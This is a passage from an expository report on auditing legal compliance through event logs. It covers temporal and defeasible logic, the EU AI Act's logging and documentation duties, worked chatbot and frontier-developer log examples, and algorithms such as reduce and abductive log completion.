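| Weakly compliant | eventually (¬*C* and *A*), and always ((¬*C* and *A*) → eventually *B*), and always (¬*C* → ¬*D*) |
| Violating | eventually (¬*C* and (*D* or (*A* and ¬eventually *B*))) |

Every possible run fits exactly one of these descriptions. The company in the example collected medical information without a court order, so its run is a violation, as the lawyers said. Alechina and colleagues concede that a real law would set a time limit for destroying the information. Without that limit, their formulas have the same weakness as the GDPR's storage rule, which cannot be refuted from any finite log.

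Governatori had anticipated this kind of answer. He accepts that he has shown only one translation to be faulty, but he considers it useless to write formulas after working out which runs are legal, because by that point people have already done the legal reasoning. Amantea and colleagues, including Governatori, repeat that such formulas would need an "external oracle" to pick out the compliant runs.

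This goes too far, because Alechina and colleagues did not list the legal runs one by one. Their formulas also classify runs that nobody considered in advance, such as one in which the court order arrives two hours after the collection. That run violates the act unless the company later destroys the information and has collected no medical information without an order. So the reply succeeds on the question of whether temporal logic can express these rules.

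Part of Governatori's objection survives as a point about maintenance. Someone had to notice that "permitted to collect personal information" comes down to "has a court order", and write *C* into the rule on medical information. In defeasible logic, the program makes that connection itself:

- ⇒O ¬*A* ⊗ *B*
- *C* ⇒P *A*
- ⇒O ¬*D*
- P*A* ⇒P *D*

Each permission is stronger than the matching prohibition. If the legislature later allowed collection with the person's consent, the author would add one rule, consent ⇒P *A*, with its priority, and the permission to collect medical information would follow. In the temporal version, the author would have to replace *C* with "*C* or consent" everywhere it occurs. A shared definition of "permitted to collect" would reduce that work, but the author would still have to add each new condition to it by hand.

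This drawback is probably minor for the AI duties that a log can test. Article 50 and the state reporting duties have few exceptions, and one permission rarely depends on another. These duties depend on dates and on matching a report to the right model or incident, which MonPoly's logic handles directly. Defeasible rules seem better suited to Article 5, where the exceptions to the ban on biometric identification have conditions of their own.

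### Why a log is easier to check than a design

The time needed to check a design depends on the number of runs it allows. A process with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions allows 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. The largest telecoms process had eleven decisions with two options and one with three, so it allowed at most 2¹¹ × 3 = 6,144 combinations, ignoring loops. Ten more yes-or-no decisions could multiply that by 1,024. If the time grew in proportion, 40 seconds would become more than 11 hours.

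A cleverer program might avoid going through the runs one by one, but there are limits to how far this can help in general. Colombo Tosatto (2015), in *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, proves two results for duties that have triggers and deadlines and allow compensation:

- Deciding whether a design has at least one compliant run is NP-complete.
- Deciding whether all its runs comply is coNP-complete.

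No known method solves every problem of either kind in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such a method would settle the P versus NP question, a major open problem in computer science.

Restricted designs are easier to check. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for processes that have no loops and whose branches are properly nested. A duty's trigger, requirement and deadline must also each be a single fact. Many AI release processes would not qualify, because sending a model back for more training until it passes its tests creates a loop.

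The same theory explains why logs are easier. Proving that a design is faulty takes only one run that breaks a rule, and anyone can check that run quickly. An auditor with a log already has the runs and only has to check them. Burattin and colleagues show that the main loop of their algorithm takes time proportional to the number of traces, rules and events. Matching events to pending duties can add to this, but at worst the total time grows with the square of a trace's length. If 500 duties were pending and 500 later events matched none of them, the program would make 250,000 comparisons, which a computer can do quickly. Burattin and colleagues tested the method on artificial logs of up to five million events. A chatbot with 100,000 sessions a day and five events per session would produce that many in ten days.

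Rules with variables can take more computation to check. In *Monitoring the Internet Computer*, Basin, Dietiker and colleagues applied MonPoly to the Internet Computer, a distributed platform that runs on more than 1,200 machines around the world. On logs from the platform's normal operation, MonPoly could check half of the applicable policies while events were still arriving. A company needs that speed if it wants to stop a violation in progress, but a regulator can check last year's records more slowly.

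### Four chatbot sessions checked by hand

Article 50 requires disclosure by the first interaction, except in obvious cases. The invented log below tests this duty. It starts at 09:00:00, when session D is already under way.

| Session | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| A | 09:00:20 | session opens |
| A | 09:00:21 | AI notice appears |
| A | 09:00:35 | user sends a message |
| B | 09:04:00 | session opens |
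| B | 09:04:10 | user sends a message |
| B | 09:04:50 | AI notice appears |
| C | 09:07:00 | session opens |
| C | 09:07:08 | user sends a message |
| C | 09:09:30 | session closes |
| D | 09:00:03 | user sends a message |
| D | 09:01:20 | user sends a message |
| D | 09:02:00 | session closes |

Sessions A and B took place in a customer support chat where the system calls itself Sam. A reviewer has recorded that users would not find it obvious that Sam is an AI. Session C took place on a page headed "AI recipe generator", and nobody has yet recorded whether the heading makes it obvious that the system is an AI.

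If the user's first message counts as the first interaction, the rule for a session *s* is

always ((first_message(*s*) and ¬obvious(*s*)) → once notice(*s*))

In session A, the program finds a notice 14 seconds before the first message at 09:00:35, so the session satisfies the rule. In session B, there is no notice at or before 09:04:10. One appears 40 seconds later, but "once" covers only events up to that point, so the session violates the rule. Regorous would give the same verdicts by adding the duty to its list at the first message and checking whether "notice shown" was already among the known facts.

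Session C contains no notice, so the verdict depends on whether it was obvious that the system was an AI. The log doesn't record this because nobody has looked at the page, so the correct verdict is "undetermined". A program can return that verdict only if the rule marks "obvious" as a matter for human judgement. Otherwise, a program that treats unrecorded facts as false will report a violation, and so will one with defeasible rules, because the duty applies until someone proves the exception.

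Session D causes a different error. Its first logged message, at 09:00:03, may not be the first in the session. If the program treats it as the first, it reports a violation, although the notice may have appeared at 08:59. The rule's author could prevent this by requiring a recorded opening before any message counts as the first, but then session D never triggers the rule and the program counts it as satisfied, which the log doesn't support either. The author needs a separate test that returns "undetermined" for any session with messages but no recorded opening.

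| Session | First logged message counts as first | Recorded opening required | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| B | violated | violated | violated |
| C | violated | violated | undetermined |
| D | violated | satisfied | undetermined |

Even a correct verdict applies only to the session that was checked. The legal duty concerns the system's design, and one late notice doesn't prove that the design is faulty. In session B, the provider may have programmed the notice to appear first, and the user's slow connection may have delayed it. That explanation would be plausible if the notice came late in three of 100,000 sessions, on different phones and networks. But if it came late in every session on one version of the app, the log would be strong evidence that the design of that version is faulty.

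Similarly, a log without violations doesn't prove that the system complies with Article 50. If the system also has a voice mode that gives no notice, and nobody used it that week, every session could satisfy the rule even though the design breaches the article.

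## Finding a record for each fact the rules need

Two of the four chatbot sessions had no clear verdict because the log lacked a fact the rules needed. Every predicate in a rule needs a record showing whether it is true, and that record must still exist when an auditor asks for it. The EU AI Act requires event logs for high-risk AI systems. For general-purpose models, even the most capable, it requires documents, evaluations and reports but no event log. An auditor of these models therefore has to rely largely on records that developers keep for their own reasons.

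### What the Act requires for high-risk systems

Article 12 of the amended Act, in Osborne Clarke's version, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. For most systems, the article lists only the purposes the log must serve: helping to identify risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring after the sale, and letting deployers monitor how the system operates. A recruitment filter that logs its errors, scores and software updates might serve all these purposes, but a rule on human oversight could not be checked against the log unless it also recorded whether a recruiter looked at an application before rejecting it.

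Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified each result. An auditor can look for wrong matches, but not for wanted people whom the system missed, because images without a match don't have to be in the log. Storing those images would let the auditor look for missed people too, but the log would then contain the face of everyone who walked past the camera.

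The Act sets very different periods for keeping logs and documents.

| Record | Who keeps it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Articles 19 and 26(6)) | provider and deployer, each for the logs under its control | a period that suits the system's purpose, at least six months |
| Technical documentation, quality management documents, certifiers' decisions, declaration of conformity (Article 18) | provider | until ten years after the system went on the market |

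Article 19 covers only logs "under its control", meaning the provider's. If a customer runs the system on its own servers, the provider may have no logs, and Article 19 doesn't oblige it to obtain them. Article 21 gives authorities access to a provider's logs on a reasoned request, but again only to those under the provider's control, so an authority may have to ask the customer instead.

### A question in the seventh month

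Suppose a company sells a recruitment filter and keeps its logs for the minimum period.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | the filter goes on the market |
| 6 March 2028 | the filter gives an applicant a low score, and a log entry records the score and the recruiter's review |
| 6 September 2028 | the six months end |
| 7 September 2028 | the provider deletes the entry |
| 2 October 2028 | the applicant complains, and an authority asks whether a recruiter reviewed the score |
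| 10 January 2038 | the ten years for the technical documentation end |

The entry would have shown the authority whether anyone reviewed this score, but by October it no longer exists. The technical documentation will be available for another nine years, but it only describes how recruiters were supposed to review scores. Unless the employer kept its own copy of the entry, the correct verdict on the review is "undetermined".

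The provider may still have met its duty to keep the log, but a program can confirm this only if the deletion left a trace. If the entry has simply vanished, the log looks the same as if the provider had deleted it in April or never created it. A short deletion record would solve this problem. It would give the entry's number, the dates of creation and deletion, and the reason, without the applicant's name or score. The program could then check that

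deletion date > creation date + six months.

Six months might also be too short. Article 19 requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and if applicants have a year to bring a discrimination claim, the company arguably has to keep a recruitment filter's logs for at least that long. But data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, and Article 19 lets that law override the six-month minimum. The rule base therefore needs a maintenance obligation to keep each entry, followed by an obligation to delete it. Someone at the company has to choose the date when the first ends and the second begins.

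A complaint in the fifth month should suspend the deletion. The log should record the suspension as a separate event, because otherwise a program would report the company for keeping the data too long.

### Documents instead of logs for general-purpose models

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) says the law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Automatic logging falls under the rules on systems. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, including the data, the amount of computation and the evaluation results. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to document adversarial tests and track serious incidents. Tracking incidents is the closest of these duties to keeping a log, but neither article requires software to record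 events as they happen.

A description written afterwards can omit details that an event log would record. Suppose a developer documents that it tested a model for cyberattack skills before releasing it on 20 May. The log might show that the developer tested version 14 from 3 to 5 May, then trained the model further and released version 17. The documentation would be loosely accurate even though nobody tested the version that customers received.

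Some frontier models are used in systems that keep logs. From December 2027, for example, a recruitment filter built on one must log its events. But those logs belong to the filter's provider and its customers, and they contain nothing about how the developer trained the model or protected its weights.

Article 91 also allows the Commission to go beyond the standard documents and ask a model's provider for any information it needs to assess compliance. Cooley notes that the Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. However, a provider can hand over only the records it has made, and the Act doesn't specify which events it should record.

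### Standards for AI logs

Two technical standards are meant to settle what a high-risk system's log should contain. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it. Voting on a draft of ISO/IEC 24970 ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that the European standard had gone out for comment. DIN, the German standards body, also lists the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft on its undated project page, *Artificial intelligence*.

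According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the AI Act. For a compliance checker, the most useful part may be the international standard's information model, which iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* mentions in its overview of an earlier draft. If all providers structured their log entries the same way, a regulator could run one set of rules on many companies' logs without mapping each log by hand.

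The contents list of the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers events that point to hazards, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events for monitoring by providers and deployers, as well as storage, log protection and privacy. The German engineering association VDE adds that the draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as in its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as in its users. Providers will also have to keep reassessing which events to log. An event that a rule relies on may therefore be renamed or dropped from later logs, so each rule should specify which version of the log format it expects.

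These standards are voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to follow them. Once the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that complies with the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to reach that stage. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act. Digital Policy Alert reports that it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and listed on 14 October, 94 days later. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date for the logging standard. If listing again takes 94 days, companies will be able to rely on the logging standard from 1 September 2027, three months before the duties on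 listed high-risk uses begin. Three months is little time to rebuild a logging system, so many providers will probably have to work from the drafts.

The European draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. It may help with logging for a chatbot or a recruitment filter, but it isn't designed for recording who approved the release of a frontier model or who copied its weights.

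### Which records frontier developers have

Frontier developers nevertheless produce many records as they work. The table lists the facts their duties depend on. The internal records are typical of large software and AI companies and may differ between developers.

| Fact | Records | Who holds them | Time-stamped and machine-readable? | What they show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | public summary; internal lists of datasets; crawler logs | summary: anyone; the rest: developer | summary: only roughly dated; crawler logs: both | which kinds of data the developer used, but not whether it had the right to use them |
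| Training compute | total in the technical documentation; job records of the computing cluster | developer, often also its cloud company | total: no; job records: both | how long the chips ran, but not directly how many operations they performed |
| Evaluations and their dates | evaluation reports; output files of the test software | developer, outside evaluators | reports: dated prose; output files: both | that tests ran and what the scores were, but not whether the tests were good enough |
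| Risk decisions | minutes, emails, approvals in a ticket system | developer | approvals: both; the rest: dated prose | who approved what and when, but not whether the decision was sound |
| Access to model weights | access logs of the storage system | developer, often also its cloud company | both | which account opened the file, but not who was using the account |
| Internal deployment | usage logs; summaries of risk assessments for the state | developer; state authority for the summaries | usage logs: both; summaries: dated prose | that staff or AI agents used the model, but not whether the developer judged the risk correctly |
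| Incidents | alerts, tickets, reports to authorities | developer; authority once it has a report | alerts and tickets: both; reports: dated prose | that someone noticed and reported an incident, but not that nobody missed one |

For most of these facts, a program can detect that an act took place and when. An evaluator's output files would also help a human expert judge the quality of the tests. The most useful records are internal, and outsiders see only the summaries and reports that developers write from them.

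Even a purely numerical fact, such as whether a model passes the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations, can need several records. Suppose a cluster's job records show that 30,000 chips ran for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and that each chip can perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips never reach their maximum speed for long, so the total depends on the share of it that they achieved:

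total = number of chips × maximum speed × seconds × share achieved

The total is 1.04 × 10²⁶ at 40%, so the law applies, but at 35% it is 9.1 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. A program needs a measurement of that share, which job records may not include. It also needs a record of which later fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning jobs belong to the same model, because a later run of 10²⁵ operations would bring even the lower total above the threshold.

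### What the training-data summary leaves out

The public record of training data is the summary that Article 53 requires. The Commission published a template for it in July 2025. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and state whether they licensed private data, used their customers' data or trained on the output of other models. For data from the web, they describe their crawlers, give the months the crawlers were active, and list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content collected. Smaller companies may list fewer domains. Providers also describe how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

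This is enough to check that a summary exists and has every section filled in, but the template does not require individual works, most of the domains or exact quantities. For text, a provider chooses among three size ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words).

The dates are also too coarse for some questions. Suppose a newspaper tells AI crawlers to stay away from its site from 10 May 2027. A developer's summary lists the newspaper's domain and gives January to September 2027 as the collection period. Even if the developer has filled it in perfectly, the summary doesn't show whether the crawler copied the articles in February, before the newspaper objected, or in August, after it had objected. The developer's crawler log could show this, because it would contain the address and time of each page request.

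The template had to balance openness against trade secrets, and a list of every page would be too long for most readers. A developer could keep the detailed log for auditors and publish only the summary. Article 53 doesn't expressly require keeping the log, so a developer that deletes its crawler logs after training could still have a complete summary.

### Creating the missing records

Evaluations and release decisions are rare and important enough to justify entries made specially for an auditor. An entry for an evaluation could contain:

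- the model version, identified by a hash of the file with its weights;
- the name and version of the test;
- the start and end times;
- a hash of the results file;
- the name and role of the person responsible.

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. If anyone changes the file, its hash changes, so an auditor can tell whether the results in a folder are the ones the entry refers to. The person responsible then signs the entry digitally with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the entry was signed with that secret key and that nobody has altered it since.

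A signed entry can still be false, for example because an employee gave it a false date. An outside time-stamping service can limit this by certifying that the entry existed at a certain moment. EU law presumes that a time stamp from an officially qualified service is accurate. But the time stamp would not prove that the developer recorded every evaluation, including the ones that went badly.

An entry for a release decision would name the model version *m* and the evaluation *e* that the decision relied on. A program could then test the following rule:

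always (deployed(*m*) → once (for some *e*: approved(*m*, *e*) and once evaluated(*m*, *e*)))

Before anyone deploys a version, someone must have approved it based on an evaluation of that same version. The developer that tested version 14 and released version 17 would violate this rule, because the two versions have different hashes.

The program could also check whether the right person gave the approval. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk and describe the allocation in their safety frameworks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these responsibilities as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. If a developer also kept a dated list of who held each role, the program could compare that list with the signatures,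 but it could not check whether the person had read the evaluation.

### One event, several objects

Frontier records are also complicated because one event often concerns several things at once. XES, the established format for exchanging event logs, puts each event in a single trace. That suits a grant application or a chat session, but an incident may involve two models, and one evaluation may cover several. The following example uses an invented log that ends on 25 May 2027.

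| Time | Event | Models | Deployment | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May, 09:00 | evaluation completed | M1, M2 | | |
| 6 May, 12:00 | model deployed | M1 | public service | |
| 7 May, 12:00 | models deployed | M1, M2 | internal coding | |
| 20 May, 14:00 | incident identified | M1 | public service | I1 |
| 21 May, 09:00 | incident identified | M1, M2 | internal coding | I2 |
| 22 May, 16:00 | report sent | M1 | public service | I1 |

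Suppose a program sorts these events into one trace per model and checks that a report follows each incident within 72 hours. The trace of M1 contains two incidents, including I2, and then a report, so the program finds no violation. The trace of M2 contains I2 but no report, so the program finds a violation. I2 therefore counts as reported for M1 but unreported for M2. The evaluation also appears in both traces, so adding up the evaluations across traces counts it twice.

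OCEL, a format for object-centric event logs, avoids this by letting an event refer to any number of objects. The program can then look for a report linked to each incident. Whichever model one looks at, the developer reported I1 after 50 hours and missed the 24 May 09:00 deadline for I2.

The format does not link the records by itself. A model may have one name in the ticket system where an engineer records an incident, another on the release page and a third on the computing cluster. Someone has to introduce common identifiers, preferably before the first incident, because reconstructing the links a year later may be impossible.

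### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

The cost of storage is rarely a good reason not to keep a log. If a chatbot has 100,000 sessions a day and logs 500,000 entries of one kilobyte each, those entries take up about 92 gigabytes after six months. At a cloud storage price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost less than two dollars a month. Staff time costs much more because someone has to map the entries to legal terms, as with the grant applications. A frontier developer would have to do this across several systems that weren't designed to work together.

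Privacy is a stronger objection, but how strong depends on what the log contains. To test whether a chatbot disclosed that it was an AI, a program needs the times of the notice and the first message, not what the user wrote. Most deadline rules need similarly little data. To detect a model's deception, however, a reviewer may have to read the conversation or the model's working steps. A developer could log the basic events of every session and save the full text only when a monitor flags something, but it would then lose the text of any incident the monitor missed.

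Access logs also record employees' working habits. Replacing names with codes helps protect their privacy, but someone needs to be able to reverse the codes to investigate a suspicious entry. Coded data remains personal data under the GDPR, so the company has to justify how long it keeps the logs.

Trade secrets are a serious concern for frontier developers. A log of evaluations could reveal when a new model will be ready and what it can do, and a log of weight access could show a thief which accounts to attack. For high-risk systems, the Act reduces the risk of disclosure by requiring authorities to keep the logs they obtain from providers confidential. A developer could also run the rules on its own premises and give the regulator only the verdicts and the log entries that support them, but the regulator would then have to trust the developer's copy of the log.

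Fuller logging is easiest to justify for evaluations, release approvals and access to weights. These events are rarer than chatbot sessions, involve little data about the public, and supply facts that several frontier duties depend on. Storing every conversation is much harder to justify, because it would expose millions of users and do little to help check most of the rules.

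## Checking when facts are missing or need human judgement

Better logging would supply many of the facts that frontier duties depend on, but logs will still have gaps, and no log entry can show whether an evaluation reflected the state of the art. The reduce algorithm in Garg, Jia and Datta's *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) handles both problems. It checks as much of a rule as the log allows and returns the rest as a new rule, the residual policy. An auditor can then answer the open questions or run the algorithm again once the log has grown.

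### True, false or unknown

An atomic statement, or atom, is a predicate with its blanks filled in, such as "Alice requested her record on day 3". Many checkers treat every atom as either true or false. Garg and colleagues add a third value, so a log makes each atom true, false or unknown. An atom can be unknown for several reasons:

- It needs human judgement. For example, no program can tell from a log whether a hospital found a patient's death suspicious.
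- It concerns the future. On day 7, nobody knows whether the hospital will answer Alice by day 33.
- The record is in another system. A hospital may keep its messages on one server and its staff list on another.
- The log has gaps, so events may have happened that it doesn't show.

Garg and colleagues call a predicate subjective if it needs human input, and objective if a program can decide it.

An unknown atom doesn't always affect the result, because "*p* and *q*" is false if either part is false, and "*p* or *q*" is true if either part is true. If a rule allows a disclosure for treatment or with the patient's consent, a recorded consent shows that the disclosure was allowed, so nobody has to investigate its purpose.

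As the log grows, an unknown atom can become true or false, but an atom that is already true or false never changes. The method therefore assumes that existing entries are correct. If someone later finds a wrong timestamp, the auditor has to start again from the original rule.

### A request for medical records

The main example in the paper is a rule based on US health privacy law. If a person requests her information, someone in the records department must respond at the earliest feasible time, and within 30 days at most. In simplified notation, for a request by person *p* for information *i* on day *t*:

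requested(*p*, *i*, *t*) → for some *q*, *m* and *t′* from *t* to *t* + 30: records_staff(*q*) and sent(*q*, *p*, *m*, *t′*) and contains(*m*, *p*, *i*) and not feasible(*p*, *i*, *t″*) at any logged time *t″* from *t* until just before *t′*

Two of these predicates are subjective. A program can't decide when a response was feasible, and it can't reliably tell what a message written in ordinary language contains.

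The log has entries on days 1, 3 and 7, and the only request is Alice's, on day 3, for her medical record. The first run of reduce, after day 7, takes these steps:

1. It looks up every request in the log and finds Alice's.
2. It puts her request into the rule. Someone in records must now send Alice her medical record between day 3 and day 33.
3. It looks for a response, finds none, and keeps this duty.
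4. It adds the original rule for all requests other than Alice's, because later entries may contain more of them.

On day 11, Bob from the records department sends Alice a message, M. The second run starts from the residual policy of the first run:

1. It finds no new requests, so the general rule stays as it is.
2. It finds one possible response, Bob's. Day 11 is early enough and Bob works in records, so the program removes those conditions.
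3. It keeps what the log can't decide, which is whether M contained the record and whether an earlier response was feasible.
4. It also keeps the possibility that some other response by day 33 will fulfil the duty.

The new residual policy has this form:

((contains(M, Alice, record) and not feasible on day 3 and not feasible on day 7 and not feasible at any other time between days 3 and 11 that later turns up in the log) or another response by day 33 meets the conditions) and the rule holds for all other requests

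The auditor now has three questions to answer. Did M contain Alice's medical record? Was it infeasible to respond on day 3? Was it infeasible on day 7? If Bob sent the wrong file, M did not contain the record, and Alice's request stays open until day 33.

The formula tests feasibility only at times when the log has an entry. If the log has no entry for day 5, the auditor won't have to consider whether Bob could have responded that day. A busier hospital, with more log entries, would therefore face a stricter test for the same delay. Adding an entry for every working day would remove this difference.

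### What the theorems guarantee

Garg and colleagues prove three properties of reduce:

- **Termination.** Every run ends. This isn't obvious, since the rule covers all possible messages and times, and there are infinitely many of both. Like MonPoly, the program accepts only rules that limit it to a finite number of cases, and it can test a rule for this before it reads any log.
- **Correctness.** However the log grows, the residual policy is true exactly when the original rule is true, and false exactly when the original rule is false. An auditor who settles the residual policy has therefore settled the original rule.
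- **Minimality.** The specific atoms left in the residual policy all come from the original rule, and the log leaves every one of them unknown. The auditor never has to look up a fact that the log already contains.

Minimality doesn't ensure that every question left for an auditor affects the result. Suppose a rule allows a disclosure if its purpose is treatment, or if its purpose is something else and the patient has consented. If the log records the patient's consent, the disclosure is lawful whatever its purpose. But reduce still returns "the purpose is treatment or the purpose is not treatment", so an auditor has to investigate the purpose even though it can't change the result.

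The reduce algorithm can also help before anyone acts. In *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, Datta, Blocki and colleagues suggest adding a planned disclosure to a copy of the log and running reduce on it. The residual policy then lists what an employee should check before making the disclosure. An AI developer could do the same with a planned release.

### When "not logged" means "did not happen"

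Many programs treat anything missing from the log as false. Garg and colleagues use another example to show when this is safe. Their rule allows someone to send a patient's health information only if it goes to the patient's doctor for treatment or if the patient has already consented. On day 7, A sends B a message about C's medication. B isn't C's doctor, and the log contains no consent from C. An auditor checks the log on day 10.

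If the log is complete up to day 10, C never consented and A broke the rule. But if C signed a paper form on day 2 and nobody entered it, the disclosure was lawful and a report of a violation would be wrong. Unless the log is assumed to be complete, `reduce` leaves open whether C consented.

The paper calls a log complete for the past if, up to a certain time, it settles every atom and includes every relevant moment. Some rules have no subjective predicates and must hold at every moment, judged only by what has happened so far. Garg and colleagues prove that, for these rules and such logs, the program reports a violation at the next run after one occurs, and only if one has occurred.

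A gap in the log can also hide a violation. If A tells B about the medication by phone and nobody records the call, a program that treats unlogged events as false will miss the violation. The log may also be more complete for some predicates than for others. A storage system may automatically record every access to a model's weights, so a missing entry is good evidence that nobody opened the file through that system. If managers sometimes approve requests by email, a missing approval entry is much weaker evidence that nobody gave approval. Whoever writes the rules should decide for each predicate whether a missing entry means "false" or "unknown".

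### How much of a health privacy law a program can check

The same group had already formalised the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. The rule's 84 clauses on disclosing patients' information contain 881 atoms. Garg and colleagues estimated how many of these atoms a program could decide.

| Kind of atom | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objective already | 303 | 34% |
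| Subjective, but a program could decide it after a modest redesign | 402 | 46% |
| Subjective even after the redesign | 176 | 20% |

The redesign includes changes such as standard message formats, for example with a field for the sender's purpose. With the redesign, a program could decide every atom in 17 clauses, at least 80% of the atoms in 24 more, and at least half in another 29. It could decide none of the atoms in six clauses.

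The figures depend heavily on the redesign. In the paper's clause-by-clause list, only one of the 17 fully automatic clauses has no subjective atoms before the redesign. Five clauses, a small part of the law, contain nearly half of the atoms that the redesign would mechanise (197 of 402).

All these figures count atoms in formulas, not real cases. Each clause counts once, whether it applies a thousand times a day or once in ten years. Garg and colleagues say a more accurate estimate would require real data on how often each clause applies. The percentages also don't measure how often the program reaches a verdict. If a clause joins four objective atoms and one subjective atom with "and", the program can decide 80% of the atoms, but the verdict still depends on a human whenever the four objective atoms are true.

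The redesign would make some of the 402 atoms easier to read but no more reliable, because the program would test the purpose the sender entered, which may not be the real one. Datta and colleagues report that health workers have opened the records of celebrities, relatives and neighbours out of curiosity or for financial gain. An employee who does this could select "treatment" as the purpose, and the program would accept it.

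Later tests concentrated on speed. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) used an implementation of reduce to check simulated logs against the HIPAA Privacy Rule and found it fast enough for practical use. In *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*, Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues present a newer algorithm that stores intermediate results where it can, to avoid searching the whole log each time. On artificial logs, it ran up to 2.5 to 6.5 times as fast as a method very similar to reduce for HIPAA rules, and up to 1.5 times as fast for rules on financial privacy. Neither test measured how many questions a real hospital's auditors would have to answer, or how well they would answer them.

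Other researchers have tried to reduce auditors' workload. Datta and colleagues describe an algorithm that recommends how many actions of each type to inspect, based on the losses from violations in earlier rounds. *Automating Audit with Policy Inference* (Bichhawat, Fredrikson and Yang, 2021) describes a method in which an auditor approves small pieces of a policy and a program applies them to similar entries later. Both methods need many similar cases, so they would be of little use for a frontier developer's few releases.

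### Filling the gaps with hypotheses

*Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) fills gaps in a log by abduction, which means reasoning from observations to a possible explanation. The program it describes takes a model of the permitted process and an incomplete trace, and looks for missing events that would make the trace a permitted run.

Their example is a simplified procedure for getting a permit to stay in Italy. An EU citizen who stays longer than 30 days arrives, gets an identity certificate, presents it and receives the permit. If the trace shows the arrival, the certificate and the permit, the program hypothesises that the person presented the certificate before receiving the permit. The result can be one of three:

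- **Strong compliance:** the trace follows the process without any hypotheses.
- **Conditional compliance:** the trace follows the process if the hypothesised events took place.
- **Non-compliance:** no hypotheses can make the trace fit. For example, one trace contains both the identity certificate and a document check that the process requires only of other applicants.

An analyst can mark each activity as always, possibly or never recorded. If an activity is always recorded, the program can't assume that it happened when the log doesn't show it, so a trace that lacks a necessary event of this kind doesn't comply.

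These markings can change the result of a compliance check. Chesani and colleagues tested the program on their version of Frankfurt University's admission process, which has 29 activities. When the program had no information about which activities the system records, it classed a trace with a single event as conditionally compliant. It found two ways to complete the trace with a limit of 16 events and 16 ways with a limit of 32. When the researchers marked about half of the activities as always or never recorded, the program found no way to complete a one-event trace.

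A finding of non-compliance can depend on the maximum number of events the check allows. With no markings, a trace of five events had no valid completions under a limit of 16 events but had six under a limit of 32, because the process contains a loop. An auditor who used the lower limit would have reported a violation that a longer, permitted run could explain.

### When the missing record would have been incriminating

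Chesani and colleagues assume that people followed the process and that only the log is faulty. This makes sense for reconstructing what probably happened, but an auditor must find out whether people followed the process. Suppose an AI developer requires an approval before anyone copies a model's weights. The table shows how each method handles three situations, assuming no activities are marked as always recorded in the abductive program.

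| What happened | What the log shows | Missing means false | reduce, log possibly incomplete | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with approval | copy only | violated (wrong) | undetermined | conditionally compliant |
| Copy without approval | copy only | violated (right) | undetermined | conditionally compliant |
| Copy without approval | nothing, because someone deleted the entry | satisfied (wrong) | no question about this copy | no hypothesis needed |

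No method finds the deleted copy, because nothing in the log shows that it existed. If the log records the copy but not the approval, treating missing entries as false can make an honest developer with poor records look guilty. Abduction can make a guilty developer look compliant by assuming an approval that nobody gave. Reduce avoids both mistakes but leaves a question that someone has to answer. If the regulator never follows up, a developer that destroys its approval records does better than one that keeps a record of a refusal.

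The rules can remove this advantage by requiring the developer to log every approval. A copy without a logged approval then violates the logging duty, whether or not a manager approved the copy. Marking approvals as always recorded has a similar effect in the abductive method. For general-purpose models, the logging duty would have to come from the developer's own safety framework or a future law.

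An auditor can still use abduction's hypotheses to decide what to ask the developer for, such as an approval dated before the copy. Until the developer produces that approval, a compliance report should give the result as "undetermined", because readers could easily mistake "conditionally compliant" for a pass.

### The duty to evaluate a frontier model

The evaluation duty in Article 55 of the AI Act calls for standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. It also calls for documented adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully, to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Since the article sets no deadline, the following rule assumes that the evaluation must come before the release. For a model *m*, an evaluation *e* and an adversarial test *a* within it:

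released(*m*, *t*) → not systemic(*m*), or for some *e*, *a* and *t′* ≤ *t*: evaluated(*m*, *e*, *t′*) and labelled_adversarial(*e*, *a*) and documented(*a*) and standardised(*e*) and state_of_the_art(*e*) and adversarial(*a*) and targeted(*a*)

| Atom | Meaning | Type |
|---|---|---|
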